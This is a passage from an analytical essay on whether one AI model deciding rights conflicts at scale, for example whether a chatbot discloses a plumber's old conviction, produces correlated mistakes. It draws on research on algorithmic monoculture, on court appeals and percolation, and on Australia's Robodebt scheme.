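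A more ambitious remedy is to take the final weighing away from the model. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, had 21 models compare pairs of answers on 87 qualities, such as clarity and correctness, and estimated how much each quality counted in each model's overall choice. The weights inferred from one half of a model's choices closely matched those from the other half, so each model did have a characteristic weighting over many decisions. The researchers then kept the models' judgments of the separate qualities but combined them with new weights, fitted to the preferences they wanted to match. Agreement with those preferences rose from 66.5% to 72.0% on average, and rose for all 21 models.

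A chatbot could in principle balance rights in this way. The model would grade how seriously an answer would harm the plumber's privacy and how much the customer needs it, and a published formula would turn those grades into a decision, much as Alexy proposed. But Cao and colleagues studied the quality of answers, not rights, and the fitted weights predicted only about 82% of the models' choices. The model would also still assign the grades, and in the plumber's case the result depended on the grade.

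A model can also be consistent by ignoring differences that matter. A chatbot that refused every question about anyone's past would pass any test that only reworded the question, but it would also refuse a customer asking about someone she is about to give her keys to. A useful test must therefore include changes that should alter the answer as well as changes that should not.

Developers cannot count on newer models to solve the problem either. GPT-5.2 was the steadiest of the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested, and Suttle and Lillis found that large models usually changed their verdicts less than small ones when the order changed. But Samway and colleagues found no systematic effect of model size on how readily models accept limits on rights, and Hu and colleagues found that newer models were no fairer than older ones. Replacing a model can also create inconsistency. Google withdrew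 Gemini 3 Pro before Suttle and Lillis had finished, so they had to continue with its successor. A customer who asks about the plumber in March and another who asks in June may get different models under the same name, so developers have to repeat the measurements with each release.

Hu and colleagues also found that the models with the most random output showed the fewest significant biases, probably because the randomness hid them. Making such a model more consistent would expose its biases without removing them, and a developer who did nothing else would have a model that made the same mistakes for every user.

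## Correlated mistakes when one weighting decides many cases

Suppose a thousand decision-makers take a thousand cases each. Each applies one weighting to all of their own cases, and each weighting has a 20% chance of being mistaken. For simplicity, assume that a mistaken weighting gets every case wrong and a sound one gets every case right. On average, 200 of the weightings will be mistaken, so 200,000 of the million people will get a wrong decision.

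If one weighting decides all one million cases, with the same 20% chance of being mistaken, the expected number of wrong decisions is still 200,000. But the actual number will be either zero, with 80% probability, or one million, with 20% probability.

*Correlated mistakes* are mistakes that tend to occur together because the decisions share a source. Write ρ for the correlation between any two decision-makers' mistakes. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if all the weightings are mistaken together or sound together. The standard deviation of the number of wrong decisions is then

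400,000 × √((1 + 999ρ) / 1,000)

where 400,000 is a million times √(0.2 × 0.8).

| Correlation between mistakes | Expected wrong decisions | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent weightings) | 200,000 | about 12,600 |
| 0.1 | 200,000 | about 127,000 |
| 1 (one shared weighting) | 200,000 | 400,000 |

Even a correlation of 0.1 among a thousand decision-makers makes the standard deviation ten times as large as it would be if they were independent. They produce the same spread as about ten independent decision-makers. Adding more decision-makers hardly reduces the standard deviation, which never falls below about 126,000.

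Human judges' decisions are also correlated, because judges read the same precedents and share some sympathies. In the war-crimes experiment, for example, federal judges leaned towards the same likeable defendant. Replacing judges with one model therefore increases an existing correlation, though nobody seems to know by how much.

### When the spread matters

Each person faces the same risk under both arrangements. The plumber has a 20% chance of a wrong decision whether he gets one of a thousand weightings or the only one. If each wrong decision does the same harm however many others there are, the expected total harm is also the same, and someone who cares only about that total has no reason to prefer either arrangement.

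The spread matters when harm grows faster than the number of mistakes. Suppose a public agency can help 250,000 wrongly exposed people a year to find new work. With independent weightings, the number who need help will almost never exceed that. With one shared weighting, there is a 20% chance that 750,000 people go without help, or 150,000 a year on average, even though the expected number of mistakes is the same in both cases.

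Correlated mistakes are worse when the harm is irreversible. A company that has wrongly charged a million customers can refund them once it finds the mistake, but a chatbot company cannot make a million customers forget what they have read about their plumbers. Even with irreversible harm, though, the spread of possible outcomes matters only if large numbers of exposures do disproportionate damage or people are especially averse to catastrophe. Otherwise, a one-in-five chance of a million permanent exposures is as bad as 200,000 certain ones, because the expected harm is the same.

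Many people are averse to a wide spread of outcomes, which is reasonable where a society might not recover from the worst case. The opposite preference is also defensible, since one weighting has an 80% chance of harming nobody, while a thousand independent ones are practically certain to harm somebody. Suppose 100,000 exposures were enough to convince former offenders that giving up crime is pointless. Independent weightings would then almost guarantee the lasting damage, while a single weighting would have an 80% chance of avoiding it. Whether the spread counts against uniformity therefore depends on how many mistakes it takes to cause that damage.

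### An arbitrary employer and an arbitrary industry

Whether a shared mistake wrongs people is a separate question from how many it harms. Creel and Hellman (2022) discuss this question for hiring and lending in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* and conclude that an isolated arbitrary decision usually wrongs no one.

Imagine an employer whose screening program favours applicants with purple shoelaces. A qualified applicant in black shoelaces complains that this is arbitrary. Creel and Hellman go through what the complaint could mean:

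- The decision was unpredictable. This gives the applicant a claim only if the employer had announced other criteria and the applicant relied on them.
- The decision followed no rule. But a program does follow rules, even silly ones.
- The decision was unreasonable. In business this most plausibly means that the program serves the employer's own aims badly.

On the last reading, the applicant is claiming that employers owe it to applicants to pursue profit efficiently, and it is hard to see why they would. The principle that like cases should be treated alike doesn't help, because a program that treats equally good workers differently is again just a poor tool for the employer's purpose. An employer who rejects people because of their race does wrong them, but the wrong is the racial discrimination, which can even be profitable.

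But when every employer uses the same program, the applicant in black shoelaces loses every job, and exclusion from a whole sector of life is serious enough to require a justification. Finding good workers is at least some justification, but a program that selects by shoelaces doesn't do that. Creel and Hellman doubt that even finding good workers would always be enough. On their account, the main problem is therefore the systematic exclusion, and arbitrariness matters because it leaves that exclusion unjustified.

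Such exclusion can arise without any plan. A program that learns from past records may mistake a coincidence in them for a pattern. If the few graduates of Williams College in the records all happened to be bad employees, the program might reject every later applicant from Williams. One medical program that seemed to recognise pneumonia in lung scans was partly relying on the word "PORTABLE", which a scanner used for sicker patients printed on its images. Rival companies that train their programs on the same records can repeat the same mistake, so breaking up a monopoly may not be enough to prevent the exclusion.

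### Does a conflict between rights fall under the exception?

Creel and Hellman qualify their first conclusion by allowing that an isolated arbitrary decision can matter morally if other rights require non-arbitrary decisions. Their examples are criminal justice, where the stakes create duties of accuracy, and cases where people have relied on announced criteria.

A court that balances rights almost certainly falls under this exception. The argument about the employer works because employers pursue their own ends and may do so badly. A judge who weighs the plumber's privacy against the customer's access has no such ends. The judge owes both of them the right decision, where there is one, and usually reasons as well. A single mistaken judgment therefore wrongs the plumber, even if every other court would have decided correctly.

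In the middle band, neither outcome necessarily violates anyone's rights, so a complaint there has to be about reasons or equal treatment. Creel and Hellman think that duties to explain decisions mostly serve other purposes, such as exposing improper motives, showing people what they could change and letting them correct false data. Correcting false data would matter a good deal to the plumber, since the chatbot may have confused him with another man of the same name.

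The company behind a chatbot is harder to classify. It runs a business, as the employer does, but the applicant asked the employer for something, while the plumber asked the company for nothing and it still decides what happens to his interests. If the law gives him a claim against the company, as privacy laws often do, a single mistaken disclosure can wrong him. Otherwise he is closer to the rejected applicant, and his complaint is strongest when every chatbot exposes him. So a court can already wrong someone with one decision, and scale multiplies that wrong. With a company, a mistake that would only be a misfortune in isolation may become a wrong when it is repeated at scale.

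### How often different systems fail the same people

The literature calls it *monoculture* when one algorithm makes all decisions of a kind, and *polyculture* when several different algorithms share them. The words come from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region that grows only one crop. Early evidence on whether shared components make systems fail the same people comes from Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*. They measure *homogenization*, a narrowing of the range of outcomes across a population, with a ratio:

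H = share of people whom every system fails / share expected if the systems failed independently

If two firms each reject 20% of applicants independently, 4% of applicants will receive two rejections. If both firms reject the same 20%, that share rises to 20%, and H is 20/4 = 5. With three such firms, H would be 20/0.8 = 25. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that people dispute what a just hiring decision is. But a "failure" in their ratio can be any rejection, so researchers could also use it in the middle band, where they can count adverse decisions without knowing which were mistaken.

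In one set of experiments, they trained simple models on German credit records and US census data to predict outcomes such as loan risk and health insurance. They trained some models on the same people's records and others on separate samples of the same population. Sharing records generally raised H but barely changed error rates, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The effect was larger for individuals than for racial groups, so a standard check for group discrimination could miss it too.

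Sharing a large general-purpose model had less consistent effects. On photographs of faces, models trained from scratch on one collection failed the same individuals more often than models built on a shared foundation. Bommasani and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suspect that the shared foundation, trained on far more images, kept the models from learning quirks of that collection. On texts, the method that left the shared foundation unchanged produced the most homogeneous outcomes, as they had predicted.

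In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023) compared three commercial products on each of eleven datasets. The products came from companies including Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On every dataset, all three failed together more often than they would have if their mistakes were independent. On one set of spoken digits, the products' error rates were 22%, 26% and 47%. If the mistakes had been independent, all three would have failed together on 2.7% of the recordings, but they did so on 12.9%.

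Improving a product did little to fix these shared failures. When one product improved, cases that both rivals had got wrong made up 27% of its possible improvements but only 10% of the cases it newly got right.

Toups and colleagues found that, on photographs of skin disease, dermatologists' successes and failures coincided more than those of the models. The models' outcomes were more alike for darker skin, but the similarity among dermatologists' outcomes did not vary with skin tone. All of these tasks have labelled answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about conflicts between rights, but they give reason to doubt that judges on the same bench, or rival chatbots, make independent mistakes.

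### Two models of hiring

A shared algorithm can reduce the quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each evaluator it replaces. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved this for two firms that each hire one candidate without seeing the candidates' true values. Each firm uses either its own recruiter, whose ranking is independent of the other firm's, or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

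Suppose three candidates are evenly spaced in quality. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's ranking models, each pair in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. Let that factor be 2 for the recruiters and 2.15 for the algorithm, so the algorithm is slightly more accurate.

| | Two independent recruiters | One shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| A given ranking puts the best candidate first | 57.1% | 59.5% |
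| The firms hire the two best candidates | 59.9% | 59.5% |
| Neither firm hires the best candidate | 11.6% | 12.9% |

With these numbers, each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both use it, the average hire is slightly worse than if both had used recruiters. The firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice. If the ranking has undervalued the best candidate, both firms act on the same mistake, whereas an independent recruiter would have assessed that candidate separately.

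The loss from sharing an algorithm is usually small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example in which the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. The loss also depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluators make. Under one standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference, and under another it can help when there are many candidates.

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends the analysis to many firms. Each firm estimates every applicant's value with some error and makes offers to those above a cutoff. Applicants accept the offer they like best. Under polyculture, the firms' estimates are independent, and an applicant needs only one of them to clear the cutoff. If very large errors are rare enough, an applicant's highest estimate becomes a reliable guide to their value as the number of firms grows. A weaker applicant may outscore a stronger one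 at one firm in four, but the chance that the weaker one has the higher top score shrinks towards zero. With enough firms, nearly all the jobs go to the best applicants even though each firm judges poorly.

Under monoculture, every firm relies on the same algorithm's estimate of an applicant, so adding firms does not correct its errors. An applicant the algorithm undervalues gets no offers, and applying to more firms does not help. But applicants who do get a job get their first choice, because every firm wants them.

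In Peng and Garg's model, the same number of people go without a job under monoculture, because there are fewer jobs than applicants and the cutoff falls until the firms have filled them all. But monoculture changes who goes without a job, and they are more likely to be people whom fully informed firms would have hired.

### A defence of monoculture

Raghavan later joined the philosopher Brian Hedden in defending monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (April 2026), they consider objections about exclusion, agency and information. They find the first two unconvincing and the third stronger but not decisive.

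If 100 people apply for a fixed 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not the firms share a ranking. Even with a shared ranking, someone rejected by one firm may be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired its favourite, the second may hire the runner-up.

A critic might answer that one biased algorithm could shut out a whole social group, whereas 90 algorithms are unlikely to share that bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can also go without a job under polyculture. For example, someone whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job if each firm hires only its top candidate and those candidates are all different. If we know nothing about the algorithms, the risk to a group is the same under both systems. The risk is higher under monoculture if every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, and higher under polyculture if none does. They add that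 a single ranking may make discrimination easier to detect.

Polyculture may spread chances more widely, but Hedden and Raghavan point out that a single algorithm can include randomness, and that a wider spread is not always fairer. If fairness called for giving two candidates chances of 90% and 10%, then 100% and 0% would be closer to that than 50% each.

Polyculture also does not guarantee that different people lose each year. Suppose two firms have one job each. One ranks three candidates Ann, Ben, Cal, and the other ranks them Cal, Ben, Ann, so Ann and Cal get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, Ben is again left without a job. Under monoculture, both firms use the same ranking, so a change in who is at the bottom always changes who loses.

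The objection about agency takes two opposite forms. The first is that monoculture gives people too little control, because someone who is rejected once cannot improve their application and try elsewhere. But a sensible algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and the chance to keep trying tends to favour people who can afford more applications. The second is that a single algorithm gives people too much control, because everyone has just one target to game. But under polyculture, a candidate might concentrate on gaming one firm's algorithm instead of becoming a better worker. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that these considerations favour neither system in general.

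They take the objection about information more seriously, since it rests on the models of hiring above. They make three replies:

- Real evaluators make correlated mistakes, because recruiters share prejudices and algorithms share data. This shrinks the advantage that the models give to independent evaluations.
- Firms that would gain from an independent source of information have a reason to seek one. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied firms that choose between shared and independent rankings. The best possible total value of the hires is at most twice what the firms achieve by acting in their own interest, as Hedden and Raghavan report, and usually much closer to it.
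- One algorithm can combine the information of many. Such a combination, a single decision procedure built from the outputs of several models, is an *ensemble*.

To test the last reply, Hedden and Raghavan simulated hiring from 1,000 candidates whose true values followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each evaluation added an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. In ordinary monoculture, all firms shared one evaluation of each candidate, while in polyculture each firm had its own. In the ensemble, all firms shared the average of those separate evaluations. Firms using the ensemble hired the best candidates, firms in polyculture came close behind, and firms in ordinary monoculture did somewhat worse. Hedden and Raghavan repeated this 1,000 times for different numbers of firms, with the firms hiring either in turn or all at once, and the order was always the same.

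The result is unsurprising because the ensemble uses every firm's information in every decision. Hedden and Raghavan concede that the ensemble may not be practical. Combining human recruiters' judgments would require each recruiter's opinion of every candidate, which might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

### Why a single system may stop learning

Hedden and Raghavan say that perhaps the most compelling objection concerns exploration, which means trying options that do not currently look best. In their simplest model, people take turns choosing between two options with unknown success rates. Each person picks the option with the better record so far, and nobody learns what the other option would have done. If the better option has a run of bad luck early on, people may stop choosing it, and then its record can never recover.

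Under monoculture, everyone adds to one shared record. Under polyculture, several groups start with the same few results but then keep separate records. Someone who later looks at all the records will still find the better option if at least one group has stuck with it. Suppose that, after a particular start, each group has a 10% chance of settling on the worse option. The chance of failure is then 10% with one group and 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1) with three. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, monoculture is always more likely than polyculture to leave society unable to identify the better option.

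Hiring forces some exploration, because firms cannot all employ the same favourite and most must go further down the list. Even so, in simulations of 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, polyculture produced better hires than ordinary monoculture and let an outside observer learn more. An ensemble that pooled all the initial information produced even better hires, and the observer learned about as much as under polyculture.

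Hedden and Raghavan do not think this is decisive against monoculture, because companies such as Google and Netflix already experiment with results that look second best. A few users who have unusual tastes or are willing to take risks can also explore enough for everyone else.

### What carries over from jobs to rights

The reply on exclusion depends on a fixed number of jobs, but rights are not usually limited in that way. A court can protect one person's privacy without leaving less protection for others. It asks whether the claim is strong enough to meet a threshold. Hedden and Raghavan grant that with a fixed threshold a candidate would be more likely to get a job under polyculture, but they set that case aside because it would mean that polyculture creates extra jobs. Fixed thresholds are normal for rights claims, so when a shared weighting undervalues one claim, the threshold does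 not fall to let other claimants in.

They make a similar concession about film awards. Every jury could honour the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more actors than separate rankings would. They expect juries to differ anyway, because nobody would watch the later ceremonies if the winners were always the same. Courts have no audience to attract in this way. Most rights conflicts don't resemble hiring, though a few do, such as when two groups want to march through the same square at the same hour.

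A threshold does not make polyculture better for everybody, however, because some people need only one favourable decision and others need all of them. Suppose there are ten chatbots, each with a 20% chance of a mistaken weighting. In one case, a customer is clearly entitled to some information and asks all ten for it. In another, a plumber is clearly entitled to privacy and customers ask all ten about him.

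| | Ten independent weightings | One shared weighting |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot answers the customer | about 1 in 10 million | 20% |
| At least one chatbot exposes the plumber | 89% | 20% |

Creel and Hellman's worry about exclusion fits the customer, who needs only one chatbot to answer. It fits the plumber badly, because one disclosure would ruin his trade, and he is much safer if all the chatbots share a weighting. The shared failures that Toups and colleagues found suggest that real figures would lie between the two columns. A litigant who appears before a single court has a 20% risk either way, so for such litigants uniformity changes only the spread of outcomes.

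The loss that Kleinberg and Raghavan found doesn't carry over easily to courts. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, applies their result to law by analogy and warns that legal institutions could make worse decisions overall if they all adopt the same algorithm, even a more accurate one. But in the hiring model the loss arises because one firm's choice takes a candidate away from the other. If two courts each decide one separate case and are right 80% of the time, they will average 1.6 correct decisions. If they share an algorithm that is right 85% of the time, they will average 1.7, though the total will vary more. Decisions can affect each other through precedent, which Corbo also mentions, but the hiring model does not describe that mechanism.

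The hiring models are also built on the assumption that every candidate has a true value, which all firms would agree on if they could see it. Hedden and Raghavan call this single objective ranking an idealization. It is tolerable for clear conflicts between rights, which have a right answer that independent judgments can help to find. Conflicts in the middle band have no right answer, so polyculture and the ensemble lose their advantage in accuracy. Exclusion remains a problem even there, because a customer whom every chatbot refuses gets no answer, whether or not any of the chatbots made a mistake.

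The result about exploration applies better to rights than to hiring. Its proof assumes that each decision-maker can choose any option regardless of what others choose. Hedden and Raghavan say the result gives a strong reason to favour polyculture where this assumption holds, and it holds for most rights conflicts. If every chatbot refused to discuss convictions more than ten years old, nobody would see what happens when one answers. Differences between decision-makers supply that evidence. For example, researchers can compare American states that seal old criminal records with states that do not, provided someone collects the results.

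Such evidence could show how many plumbers lost work and how many customers avoided a theft, but not how many lost livelihoods would be too many to accept for preventing one theft. Deliberate experiments by a company that runs a single system are also harder to justify here than on Netflix. If a chatbot reveals a former offender's conviction as part of an experiment, he may lose his trade, which is a much more serious harm than an evening wasted on a bad recommendation.

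## Appeals, precedent and disagreement between courts

When people decide similar cases differently, comparing their decisions can reveal that one of them is wrong. Courts can correct such errors through appeals, which are slow and expensive and miss many mistakes. But appeals let the losing party challenge a decision that balanced rights badly, and they occasionally change the rule for later cases.

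### How courts correct a bad balance

Suppose a newspaper plans to reprint the plumber's old conviction, and he sues to stop it. The trial judge grades the intrusion on his privacy as light because the first report is still online, and the newspaper wins. In a system organised like the US federal courts, a correction could go through seven stages.

1. Appeal. The plumber knows that he lost and what it will cost him, so he has every reason to look for a flaw in the decision.
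2. Reasons. The judge's published opinion relies on the online report. The plumber's lawyer can attack that point, because hardly anyone searches for an eighteen-year-old article, while thousands of people will read tomorrow's paper.
3. Reversal. Three appeal judges accept the argument, grade the intrusion as serious and reverse the decision.
4. Precedent. Trial judges in the region must now follow the appeal court, so the next former offender can win at trial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals*, such a ruling stands until the Supreme Court or a later panel of the same appeal court overrules it, or the legislature changes the law.
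5. Conflict. An appeal court in another region sides with the newspaper in a similar case. Lawyers call this a circuit split, and it tells the Supreme Court that the question is contestable.
6. Dissent. The Supreme Court chooses one rule for the whole country, and the outvoted judges publish their reasons for thinking it wrong.
7. Overruling. Years later, a new majority may decide that the dissenters were right.

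The last two stages can take a long time. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986), the Supreme Court allowed states to punish gay sex between consenting adults, and Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. Disagreement among judges helped lead the Court to overrule that decision seventeen years later, in *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003). The Court wrote that Stevens's analysis should have controlled the earlier case, and noted that several state courts and the European Court of Human Rights had taken the opposite view from *Bowers*.

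With a chatbot, the sequence usually stops before the first stage, because the plumber doesn't know that anyone has asked about him.

The sequence also ends in a single rule for everybody. Appeals exist partly to make courts uniform, so someone who admires appeals can't object to uniformity as such. The disagreement is about how to reach that rule, and in particular whether several courts should try different answers first.

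### Whether courts should disagree first

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic argument for waiting in *United States v. Mendoza* (1984). A US law let foreign veterans of the Second World War become citizens on easy terms if they applied by the end of 1946, but for nine months the government had no official in the Philippines who could naturalize them. Mendoza, a Filipino veteran, applied in 1978 and argued that the lack of an official had denied him due process. Other Filipino veterans had already won on that argument in a trial court, and the government had dropped its appeal after a change of administration. The lower courts in Mendoza's case therefore held that the government could not contest the point again.

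The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It observed that the government was a party to more than 75,000 of the 206,193 cases filed in federal trial courts in 1982, so it often faces the same legal question with different opponents. If the government's first defeat bound it everywhere, the law on that question would stop developing, and the Court would lose the benefit of several appeals courts exploring a difficult question. An AI company is in a similar position because it faces the same conflict between rights with millions of different people, and its weighting fixes the answer before any court has explored the question.

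This benefit put Mendoza at a disadvantage. He had the same complaint as the veterans who had won, but he had to argue it again against a government that had yielded to them. The Court accepted unequal treatment of like cases in order to learn from them.

Lawyers use the term *percolation* for letting a legal question pass through many courts before the Supreme Court settles it. Coenen and Davis (2021), in *Percolation's Value*, argue that it usually does more harm than good. While courts disagree, people with the same claim get different results, businesses don't know which rule to follow, and litigants pay to fight over the same question repeatedly. In a death penalty case in 1983, Justice Thurgood Marshall warned that prisoners would die while the Court waited for other courts to experiment. Only two years after writing the *Mendoza* opinion, Justice William Rehnquist complained that percolation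 "makes very little sense". He wrote that a litigant who lost years ago takes little comfort from learning that the defeat helped the Supreme Court see that the litigant was right.

Coenen and Davis consider five kinds of information that disagreement among lower courts might supply. The most obvious is ideas, since lower courts may think of arguments that the Supreme Court would have missed. But once the Court takes a case, outsiders send it plenty of arguments anyway. They file briefs in 98% of its cases, about 800 briefs a term. Coenen and Davis make an exception for questions about how to run a trial or an appeal, because judges have experience with these that other people lack.

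A second benefit is variety of facts. If the only case before a court concerns an embezzler who has applied to be a charity's treasurer, the court may write a rule on old convictions that allows too much disclosure. Seeing the plumber's case too would help. Coenen and Davis accept this but point out that the justices benefit only if they read the other cases, that outsiders can describe the missing situations, and that a court can rule narrowly on the case in front of it. A developer cannot rule narrowly as easily, because from the day of release the weighting has to cover every question that users might ask.

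Different rules can also serve as an experiment. In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), Justice Sonia Sotomayor defended a broader check on unreliable eyewitness evidence by observing that four appeal courts already used it without a flood of claims. Coenen and Davis checked her support for this and found only citations to the four courts' opinions, with no count of claims. Even with proper figures, the effect of a legal rule is hard to separate from everything else that differs between regions. Coenen and Davis also doubt that courts should deliberately test rules on people who never agreed to take part.

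The remaining benefits are a preview of how the public will react and a tally of how many judges favour each answer. In *United States v. Tinklenberg* (2011), for example, the Supreme Court was impressed that nearly every appeal court had rejected one reading of a statute. Coenen and Davis think polls, commentary and briefs usually supply the same signals. If the Court still wants the views of lower judges, it could take the case at once and send them a formal question while the case is pending.

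This is a persuasive answer to *Mendoza* when the Supreme Court already intends to settle a question. Asking for several opinions would do less harm than making several groups of litigants live under different rules. A developer could do something similar by having outside lawyers decide the plumber's case independently before release, without subjecting anyone to their decisions.

In practice, disagreements between courts are often never settled. The Congressional Research Service counted nearly 100 circuit splits that emerged or widened in 2025 and remained unresolved when it reported. *Which Splits?* finds that the Supreme Court is hearing fewer cases each year and is increasingly likely to leave splits in place for longer. People then suffer the harms of disagreement and never get the better rule that was supposed to justify them.

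Disagreement can also signal how hard a question is. In *Wilson v. Layne* (1999), which Coenen and Davis discuss, the Supreme Court treated a split among appeal courts as a sign that the law had not been clear, so police officers who had brought journalists into a home did not have to pay damages. Coenen and Davis reply that evenly divided briefs could send the same signal. The signal is useful in the middle band, where courts cannot converge on a right answer because there isn't one. If careful judges with the same facts keep dividing, that is some evidence that the reasons don't settle the question, and people can turn to who should have the authority to settle it. A single decision-maker who always gives the same answer produces no such disagreement, which makes a contestable question look easy.

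### Precedent and training

Buyl and colleagues measured how much discretion a list of principles leaves to the people and models applying it, and they contrast this discretion with a judge's. Precedent develops one case at a time, so other courts have a chance to review and correct it. As soon as a developer releases a model, the discretion built into it can be copied across millions of interactions.

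In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo emphasises the similarities between judges and language models. A judge with a new case looks for patterns in earlier decisions and extends them to the new facts. If several extensions fit equally well, the judge chooses between them by considering justice or policy. A language model likewise extends patterns from its training data, and developers use further training to steer it towards some plausible continuations and away from others. Caputo compares the training data to precedent in general, and the further training to the few precedents closest to the case.

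The comparison helps describe how a single decision is made, but it works less well for how errors are corrected. Caputo's judge finishes by giving reasons, from which later judges can learn which facts mattered. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a libel case, the Supreme Court explained why the lawyer Elmer Gertz was a private person and not a public figure, so later courts could check whether their own plaintiffs resembled him. A chatbot's answer about the plumber normally does not affect its answer to the next customer. Both answers come from the same training, and if that training gave privacy too little weight, another ten million answers will not correct the problem unless somebody studies them and changes the model.

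Caputo proposes bringing cases into the process earlier. AI would draft rules together with examples of how they apply, and people would respond to both. Someone who likes the rule "share public records" might change their mind after seeing how it affects the plumber. This would probably catch some bad weightings before release, but not those whose effects nobody thought to include in an example.

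### The case for central correction

Defenders of a single model can reply that this argument compares real software with an idealised court. Many people who lose do not appeal, because they lack money or stamina. Even the US government lets some defeats stand. According to *Mendoza*, the Solicitor General, who authorises its appeals, considers limited resources and crowded courts as well as the chance of winning.

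Judges who hear an appeal often defer to the first decision, especially when it involved weighing competing considerations. In *Gall v. United States* (2007), the Supreme Court told appeal courts not to reverse a sentence merely because they would have chosen a different one. The European Court of Human Rights similarly leaves national authorities a "margin of appreciation". Appeals therefore correct least in the middle band of cases, where a higher court can usually say only that the judge's answer was permissible.

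A developer can also change one model and reach every user at once, whereas a precedent takes effect gradually as judges in many courts apply it. The benefit depends on how soon the developer learns of the fault. In the earlier example of a million cases and a 20% chance that any weighting is mistaken, a thousand judges and a single model had the same expected number of wrong decisions, 200,000. If a million such cases arise every year, we can expect another 200,000 wrong decisions each year until someone makes a correction.

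| | Time until correction | Expected wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand judges | 5 years | 1,000,000 |
| One model whose fault comes to light quickly | 1 year | 200,000 |
| One model whose fault goes unnoticed | 10 years | 2,000,000 |

The times are invented, but they show that a central fix is an advantage if the developer finds the fault sooner than the courts would have found their own. The benefit also depends on the new weighting, which may be better or worse and spreads as fast as the old one did.

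### What would reveal the fault?

Coenen and Davis concede in a footnote that disagreement between lower courts probably helps the Supreme Court see which questions deserve its attention. They argue that disagreement adds little to the answer once the Court has picked a question. But the briefs and commentary they offer as substitutes all arrive after that point. The concession matters more for AI than for courts, because if one model decides every case, perhaps nobody will pick out the questions that deserve attention.

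American patent law offers a partial comparison. Practically all patent appeals go to a single court, the Federal Circuit, so splits between appeal courts can't arise in the usual way. Narechania, in *Certiorari, Universality, and a Patent Puzzle*, finds that the Supreme Court instead looks for splits between fields of law, taking an interest when patent law treats an issue differently from the rest of the law.

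A developer could look for the same kind of conflict. If British law treats a conviction as spent and the chatbot discloses it to British users, the developer has reason to investigate, even if no other chatbot behaves differently. The mismatch doesn't prove that the chatbot is at fault, since the law may be what needs changing.

Disagreement inside the system can help too. If a chatbot protects the plumber in English but exposes him in Spanish, its training has not firmly settled the question. The people who rated its answers may have divided over the same question, and a developer who trains only on the majority view loses that information. Recording the divided votes would take little effort and would show where the weighting is most contestable. However, training a model to be more consistent removes the differences between languages, and raters with similar backgrounds may never disagree.

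Complaints are the most direct signal, but they come mostly from one side. A customer who gets a refusal can press the thumbs-down button, while the plumber never sees the exchange. An appeal court hears from whichever side lost, but a developer who adjusts a chatbot in response to user feedback hears mostly from people who wanted more information, so the corrections will tend to favour disclosure.

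### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that even a clear and widely noticed fault can persist. From 2015 to 2020 the government used largely automated calculations to demand money from people it had supposedly overpaid in welfare benefits. The New Daily (2023) put the total at more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

*Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024) explains that the calculation relied on income averaging. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures often covered a much longer period, so the scheme divided them evenly across the fortnights. A student who earned nothing for thirteen fortnights on benefits, then $1,000 a fortnight in a job for the other thirteen, would have earned $13,000 that year, an average of $500 a fortnight. The student would appear to have hidden $500 in every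 fortnight on benefits. Before Robodebt, officials investigated the files with the largest discrepancies. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the figure themselves, and the department added a 10% "recovery fee" to the supposed debt.

Averaging was unlawful except as a rare last resort, and the department's own lawyers had warned before the scheme began that it was inconsistent with the legislation. Because the law was clear and no rights were being balanced, the fault should have been much easier to correct than a contestable weighting of rights.

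Some people challenged their debts before the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022, tribunal members made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and about 114 that accepted it. That is roughly one decision for every 700 people who paid. In March 2017 one member, the law professor Terry Carney, held that averaging could not legally establish a debt, but the scheme continued for another three years.

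Several of the usual stages for correcting a court's mistakes were missing. The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions, so a person who received a demand in 2018 could not cite Carney's ruling. The rulings did not bind the department in other cases. People who won had no reason to appeal, and the department had the right to appeal but chose not to. In May 2018 the department was advised internally not to challenge one defeat because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

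The department used the disagreement among tribunal members to justify carrying on, saying that not every member had rejected averaging. But according to the royal commission's findings, as reported by The Canberra Times, the 114 favourable decisions had not considered the statutes and legal principles that might make averaging unlawful. Someone who only counted decisions would have thought the question more open than it was, which suggests that a split is not a reliable guide to how hard a question is.

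The New Daily reported that a manager of the department's appeals branch told the royal commission she had not read the 2017 ruling, and that no one could read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year. That is a poor excuse for missing this ruling, but she had a point about volume. Precedent is useful partly because it identifies the few decisions that everyone needs to know about.

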